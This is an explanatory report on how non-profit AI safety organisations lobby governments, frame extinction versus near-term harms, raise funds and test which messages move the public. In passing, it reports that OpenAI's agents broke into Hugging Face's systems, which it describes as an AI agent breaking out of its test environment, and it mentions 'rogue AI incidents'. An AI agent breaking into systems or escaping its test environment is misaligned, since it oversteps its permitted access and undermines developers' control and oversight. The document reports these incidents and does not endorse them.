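# How non-profit AI safety organisations try to influence governments, the public and international bodies

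## The organisations, their aims and their routes to influence

AI safety organisations are non-profits whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, through research, advocacy or both. Several dozen of them try to persuade governments, voters and international bodies that the technology needs stronger safeguards. Their distinctive concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many expect this risk to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Most of the rules they ask for would apply first to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models.

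Many other groups that campaign on AI do not fit this description. Unions, parents' groups and civil rights bodies mostly care about near-term harms, meaning those that AI causes now or may soon cause, such as job loss, fraud, bias or harm to children. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) splits American AI politics into six camps and separates "AI safety" from the "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The camps do work together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of the AI safety organisations Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI beside those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations.

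### What the organisations do

The best-known organisations speak to the public. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It publishes open letters, runs campaigns, makes grants and works on policy in the US, the EU and the United Nations. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, does research and field-building. Its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, currently concentrates on the security of advanced chips, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety advocacy*. Encode, a youth-led group, promotes state and federal bills. ControlAI, which started in London, briefs legislators privately and runs public campaigns. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of these groups but took up advocacy late.

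Some organisations do policy research and give advice, which doesn't require a mass audience. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford University, studies how rules for AI might work and trains researchers, some of whom go on to work in government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on extreme risks. The Future Society has done much of its work on the EU's AI Act, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes mainly for officials in Washington. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, does similar work for diplomats and UN staff.

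### MIRI's change of strategy

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI's staff worked mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They changed course in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, and that the release of ChatGPT had made people, including policymakers, readier to discuss the danger, which made an international agreement to halt AI progress seem more attainable. Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set objectives in policy, communication and research, and expected research to rank below the other two. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had wanted this change for years, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical work.

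MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that research spending fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising rose from $250 to about $350,000. These figures understate the shift away from research, because MIRI (2025) counts most of its policy work as research.

### From transparency rules to a halt

The organisations agree that governments should do more and disagree widely about how much.

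| Demand | What it would require | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Frontier developers publish safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents and protect whistleblowers | Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Chip security | Governments control where advanced AI chips go and how buyers use them | CAIS Action Fund, AI Policy Network |
| Mandatory testing | Developers test models for severe risks before release | Encode and Secure AI Project (in a vetoed California bill), FLI |
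| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody develops it, at least until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents | FLI, ControlAI |
| Pause or halt | States agree to stop the development of more powerful general-purpose AI | PauseAI, MIRI |

An organisation can hold several of these positions at once, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. Policy research bodies tend to study how a rule would work rather than campaign for it.

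Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can learn to control superintelligent systems while the race to build them continues. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) think nobody can. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. This would be followed by a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. They compare this plan with a US national project to build advanced AI, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only under the Halt. The ratings are their own judgement, and they concede that their plan is difficult to implement, slows AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

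The organisations also disagree about tactics. In its communications strategy, MIRI argues that ordinary political bargaining would weaken strong laws until they were useless, and that many people at other organisations share its view in private but state a weaker one in public. People who favour smaller steps can point to California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that required safety testing, but a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency. MIRI's staff would answer that a transparency law does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Both points are correct, and how much the second one matters depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is.

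### What the law lets them do

US tax law affects how each organisation can pursue these demands. FLI and MIRI are 501(c)(3) charities. Donors can deduct gifts to them, and in return the charities may not support or oppose candidates and may lobby only within limits. A charity can opt for a fixed scale that lets it spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. On that scale, a charity of MIRI's size could spend roughly $530,000, and FLI, with six times the budget, could spend the full $1 million.

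For 501(c)(3) charities, lobbying means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose specific legislation. It does not include research, general public education or comments to regulators. A charity can therefore warn the public about superintelligence much more freely than it can campaign for a bill. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote, in a comment on a forum post by the user Roko, that 501(c)(3) status limits what MIRI does in Washington.

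Some charities set up a sister organisation for this reason. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as the CAIS Action Fund, may lobby freely and do some electoral work, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Groups that want to focus on elections can use a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

The rules are different in Britain, where a charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purpose. Political activity cannot become its only continuing work, however, and it may never back a party or candidate. A group that wants only to campaign can register as an ordinary non-profit company and give up the tax relief that charities receive.

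### Who pays

A few people who made their fortunes in technology provide most of the funding for the two organisations with the fullest published accounts. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. It granted $26.7 million of this to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications. One donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. Only the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million, matches the figures. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board.

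The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is its largest donor by far and has no role in its decisions. Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency in 2021. He expected it to cash in no more than $25 million, but it realised around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. They quarrelled publicly in March 2026, when Buterin objected that FLI had since moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy. FLI kept campaigning, which supports its statement that he has no role in its decisions. A single gift of that size can let an organisation act independently of its donor without having to convince many other donors.

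MIRI has more donors but is similarly dependent on large ones. It spent $7.7 million in 2025, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $1.8 million from about 350 donors, $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The last three gifts make up almost 90% of the total. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest grant-makers. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to start new AI safety initiatives.

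AI companies and their staff are a newer source of funding. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to super PACs that back candidates who favour AI rules. Far more could follow, as Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

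Stan worries that independent scrutiny of frontier developers will come to depend on what those developers are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that older funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen if the companies lost 80% of their value. Donors who profit from AI may still fund criticism of it, as several already do, but a crash would cut the critics' budgets along with the companies'.

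### From message to outcome

Every campaign follows the same steps. The organisation chooses a message and its framing, which is the aspect of the issue to stress and the words to use. It then picks a channel for reaching an audience, such as an open letter, a private briefing, a film or a march. This directly produces outputs, such as signatures, views or meetings, which may lead to outcomes, meaning changes in opinion, law or conduct.

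MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book and a long run of interviews brought this argument to general readers and policymakers. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the interviews drew millions of views. MIRI could offer much less evidence of outcomes. Some members of Congress had told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI said it remained to be seen whether this would lead to action.

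Even when an outcome is clear, it is hard to establish how much of it a campaign caused and how much would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours notes that several groups often work on the same issue and all claim part of the credit.

Campaigners also try to raise salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Polling that accompanied an FLI statement in October 2025 found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. The poll measured people's opinion of the issue, not how important they considered it, and legislators can ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This comes closer to measuring salience, although the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters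 dislike because of their electricity bills.

Organisations with an inside strategy seek influence through expertise, private meetings and posts in government. MIRI's researchers used this strategy when they joined the working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Organisations with an outside strategy use public pressure through media, petitions, protest and votes. In 2025, AI safety groups, child-safety advocates, artists and state officials successfully campaigned in public against a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

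Many organisations use both strategies, which can conflict. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting may lose other groups their access to a legislator's office. It also warns that overly cautious advocates can understate the danger they came to describe.

### Turning points, 2014 to 2026

FLI began in 2014, held its first conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and published the Asilomar principles for AI research in 2017. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the subject to a mass audience. In 2023, FLI published a letter calling for a pause, and CAIS published its statement on extinction. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Also in 2025, the Senate rejected the federal moratorium on state AI laws, MIRI published its book and FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

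In March 2026 FLI and its allies launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the autumn the White House produced an accord on AI safeguards, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises for not binding companies. Two days after the November midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), claimed the result as a win for the movement in *The pro-human movement is winning*. Gage was more careful, noting that Anthropic-funded committees backed Democrats who won and Republicans who mostly lost, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

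## Near-term harms or extinction: how the organisations describe the risk

An organisation that thinks AI might kill everyone has to decide whether to open with that claim. It can state the danger outright, present it as a matter of national security, or point to recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. It can also begin with harms that people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children.

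The organisations' descriptions of the risk vary a great deal. The examples below come from MIRI's description of itself, the website of the CAIS Action Fund, and ControlAI's British campaign statement, which García Martínez reproduces in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Others come from two launch announcements, Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026) and Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future is a group of parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders rather than an AI safety organisation.

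| Organisation | Wording | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | "the default outcome is human extinction" | Extinction, as MIRI's own claim |
| ControlAI | "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction, as a claim by experts |
| CAIS Action Fund | "maintain U.S. leadership in AI and protect against AI-related national security threats" | National security |
| FLI | "protecting what matters most" | Daily life |
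| Alliance for a Better Future | "safeguards that protect children, workers, and the country" | Children and jobs |

### Stating extinction outright

MIRI describes the risk bluntly because it wants a worldwide halt. In its communications strategy, MIRI argues that legislators will pass laws that strong only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It also thinks that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI expects some people to dismiss it or stop inviting it, and accepts this in exchange for a reputation for straight talk.

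In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses California's SB 1047. He had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice was wrong and that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who expected extinction would respond by asking companies for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

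The book's reception gave Soares some further evidence. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, and a sixth gave a qualified statement. The drafter of SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that the success of bluntness in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. The strategy also depends on legislators acting, so their reluctance to speak publicly is a serious limitation. Most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of writing no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

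ControlAI met the same doubts. García Martínez, who runs many of its briefings, showed the draft statement to several MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed. The wording made this easier. The statement attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives, and it includes praise for specialised AI as a boost to growth. Its only demand is for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. A legislator could therefore sign it without expecting extinction or wanting a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI raised the case for a ban later, as its conversations with parliamentarians deepened.

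### National security and recent incidents

ControlAI often warns about national security as well as extinction. In Washington it describes superintelligence as a "global and national security" risk, and its *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has gone further in this direction. It published the 2023 statement on extinction, but its Action Fund now promises to help maintain American leadership in AI. According to *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*, the center's new Frontier Security Institute will give the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress the research they need to "acquire, govern, and utilize frontier AI". Security officials already have budgets and legal powers to deal with threats, and few politicians in either party oppose American leadership.

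But opponents of regulation use the same language. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would set the US behind China. Anyone who accepts that the US should aim to lead can reasonably conclude that rules which slow American companies should wait. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit founded in 2025, tries to avoid this problem when it speaks to conservatives. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Axios that the US must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026). This framing lets a listener support negotiations while still regarding China as an adversary. It works well for controls on chip exports, which serve both safety and competition, but less well for a halt.

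Organisations can use incidents to discuss loss of control without relying on forecasts. In 2024 MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, partly because it thought the most worrying ones could not be shown until it was too late. By late 2026 MIRI was citing "a series of rogue AI incidents" as one reason a global conversation about AI had begun. Other groups have used incidents to support much smaller demands than MIRI's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter asking the White House to disclose how it would review frontier models before their wider release, Semafor reported.

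### Children, jobs and daily life

FLI calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, but its largest advertising campaign of early 2026, "Protect What's Human", focused on more immediate concerns. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in five states. In North Carolina, it spent $1.2 million on ads about relationships, values and the workforce, and called for "commonsense safety standards", according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future launched with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children.

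These messages start from what the audience already believes. Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Americans were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. But a campaign about a particular harm may lead to a law that covers only that harm. Rules on how chatbots talk to children, for example, would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

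### Different messages for different audiences

The Alliance for Secure AI has been unusually open in matching its message to its audience. In June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, it spent a six-figure sum on advertising in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two advertisements. In the one for Fox News and Newsmax, Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, then warns that productivity gains for technology companies mean eliminating their workers. In the one for MSNBC and CNN, the podcaster Ezra Klein predicts unprecedented disruption to labour markets, then Senator Bernie Sanders says that today's jobs will not exist in 10 or 15 years.

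The two advertisements differ mainly in who speaks, with each using people its audience is likely to trust. Both are about jobs, but in The Hill's description only the conservative one mentions extinction.

García Martínez opposes changing the message to please a political party, because an advocate who does so gives up the chance to persuade the listener of the real problem and will lose the listener's trust when the inconsistency comes out. García Martínez's rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." In ControlAI's 140 introductory briefings, party mattered less than expected, and less than a legislator's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems.

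García Martínez chooses explanations and examples to suit each listener, so ControlAI's and the Alliance's approaches are more alike than they first appear. However, ControlAI adapts how it explains the risk of extinction, while the Alliance left that risk out of one advertisement. The argument about trust is strongest in a parliament, where members compare what they have been told and ControlAI relies on them for introductions to colleagues. It is weaker for television advertising, especially as the Alliance openly ran two versions.

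### The distraction argument

Some critics think campaigners should not talk about extinction at all. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year, asking readers to focus on the real harm AI causes rather than "end-of-humanity hype".

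Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from the *Nature* editorial and other critics. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist.
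2. If it has these effects, it draws attention, money and regulation away from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Talk of extinction therefore distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk.

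They also reject the second premise's assumption that the total amount of attention is fixed. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do nothing about extinction.

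Uuk works for FLI and so has a stake in the dispute. The paper's argument is weakest on the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but consider this natural for an international meeting. Critics could fairly answer that the government had limited time with world leaders and used it on future risks. The California example is stronger, although it doesn't show what legislators would otherwise have done with the time they gave to SB 1047.

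The claim that talk of extinction suits the companies has become less convincing. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million against politicians they thought did not support AI development enough. If warnings about extinction had protected the industry from regulation, it would have had less reason to plan such spending on elections. A single company may still benefit from such warnings if the resulting rules fall mainly on its competitors.

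The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives *Nature* a different answer in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Many researchers put the risk from AI far higher. Anyone who dismisses the concern must therefore be extremely confident that these researchers are wrong, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to justify such confidence.

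One objection is that this reasoning would let anybody stop anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price agrees that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but says that the estimates for AI are nowhere near tiny. Those estimates are rough and contested, as Price accepts, but so are many of the numbers that risk managers have to use. The principle shows that extinction deserves serious attention, but not how much, or whether public campaigns about it detract from work on present harms. Price thinks the same community should work on both.

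### Three experiments on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

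Three of the four groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

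The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the article reports no figure.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
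| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's concern about existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms also rose in most of the estimates, whereas distraction would have lowered it, but only the increase in Study 1 was significant. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

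The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as one might expect if thinking about extinction makes other problems seem small. After correction, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found no such effect, but it was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and everyone rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes their results more fairly than the flat denial in their title.

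The experiments also cannot test the part of the argument that matters most to its proponents, which is whether years of campaigning have changed the agendas of institutions and funders. Hoes and Gilardi measured individuals' reactions to five headlines. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget, a newspaper with one front page or a parliament with a crowded timetable has to choose between them. The evidence on institutions and funders is still the sort that Swoboda and colleagues collected, such as search trends and lists of enacted laws, and it does not show what would have happened without the campaigns.

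### Joining the two messages

Many organisations now try to avoid choosing between near-term harms and extinction. The Pro-Human AI Declaration combines demands about human control with demands about companies' accountability. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The Inquirer adds that these new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Such alliances can be uncomfortable. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a British protest that PauseAI organised with a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. One programmer who took part, and who was worried about existential risk, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb".

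Some messaging links near-term harms and extinction more closely by presenting current incidents as early signs of larger ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) explains the reasoning. The firm played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its recommended script starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in and then catastrophe, and ends with proposals for regulation. The first version had relied on warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which conservatives found unconvincing. Engagious reports that the break-in made catastrophe plausible to them, though the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time.

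Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, considers this kind of research insincere. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he respects people who honestly fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He thinks this leads to exaggerated fear of data centres and job losses, and then to bad laws. MIRI shares some of this distaste, since it also believes that audiences notice manipulation.

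The objection is stronger against some parts of the script than others. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment is evidence about whether developers can control their systems, so it is directly relevant to the risk of extinction. Job losses and data centres' electricity use are much less relevant to that risk, and are in the script mainly to win the audience's confidence. They are still legitimate concerns, and a campaigner who cares about them can honestly say so.

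How much a campaign needs to discuss catastrophic risk depends on what it is asking for. Engagious found that participants supported all six of its proposed policies, including government testing and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An organisation that wants only those policies could leave extinction out, but one that wants to prohibit superintelligence would have to explain why a ban is needed.

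## Experiments on which messages move people to act

A message can make people worry about AI without making them act. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern about extinction, but participants only filled in rating scales. Organisations with an outside strategy need people to sign, write, march or vote, and a message that raises concern may do little to prompt those actions.

### Concern, intention and action

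Polls find widespread concern about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charities raise money. The proposal describes a "mobilization gap" in which most people want stronger regulation of AI but few join campaigns or press politicians for it.

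People may worry most about one AI issue but be more willing to act on another. In its *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network reported Social Change Lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare worried people most, and inferred that it was "therefore the most likely to prompt social movements". But when the lab tested which arguments made people willing to act, environmental damage came first.

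*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the gap between intending to act and acting. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three petitions on Change.org. One asked governments to promote AI and automation, one to protect workers from them, and one to do both. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign. At the end of the survey, a link took them to the petition they had chosen, and about 3% of the sample signed it, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would.

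Intended and actual signatures also favoured different petitions. Among participants who had read no political statement beforehand, the petition to protect workers received 38% of intended signatures and the balanced one 36%. Among actual signatures, the balanced petition led by 52% to 36%. The comparison is imperfect because the actual signatures came from the whole sample, including people who had read a statement. Even so, a campaigner who relied on stated intentions might have launched the less popular petition.

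In the experimental part of the study, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned most participants to read a short speech by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic speech, which predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. There was no matching rise in willingness to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced speeches lowered that willingness by about 3 points.

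### The Seismic Foundation's message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared extinction directly with other themes to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they and their co-authors showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

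The poll used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This is easier than ranking all 18 at once, and it stops people from rating everything highly, as they often do on ordinary scales.

Together the participants saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by its appearances. Here are three invented cases:

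| Message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 500 | +1,000 | +0.28 |
| B | 886 | 886 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 500 | 1,400 | −900 | −0.25 |

Message B's score is what one would expect if people chose at random. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average zero. The average would be zero, and some message would come last, whether every message moved many people to contact their representatives or none moved anyone. MaxDiff can therefore show which messages people prefer over others, but not whether any of them moves people to act.

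Messages about jobs scored highest in the test, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording mattered less. Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds and second-worst in some other groups, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by putting it last "across all demographics".

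Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or existential risk, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised these scores. But an attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe most participants have never experienced, so the results count against the particular messages about extinction more than against warnings of catastrophe in general.

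Three sentences are not many for judging a theme. One mental health message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. The results also depend on which themes were tested, and this list did not include the environment.

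The largest weakness of the message test is that participants were predicting their own behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This fits what Battiston and colleagues found when they gave people a warning about job losses and then a petition. The jobs message may have done best in the test because people worry about jobs most.

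### Why extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious. They defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People tend to expect steady change, even when they know about this bias. A scenario in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster can therefore seem unrealistic.
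- **A lack of personal reference points.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three explanations fit the message test's ranking, but the experiment did not test any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the explanations from research in other fields. Researchers could test the second, for example, by teaching some participants how exponential growth works before showing them a warning about extinction.

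Some of the study's results bear on the first explanation, that reminders of death make people turn away. When focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. The messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned death on a large scale. If reminders of death were enough to make people turn away, messages on both themes should have been less effective.

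The self-reference effect fits better, since parents can easily imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which mobilised people against nuclear war. They argue that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can find some personal connection to almost any danger that has moved people. Research on climate change is also discouraging, since many campaigns have stressed local or immediate effects to make the danger feel closer, and studies disagree about whether this helps.

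The paper adds evidence from Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, but was very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of Raine's death. This suggests that a concrete tragedy can lead people to look for remedies. However, searching for a topic doesn't show that someone will write to a legislator, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and easily affected by the news.

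### The Social Change Lab trial

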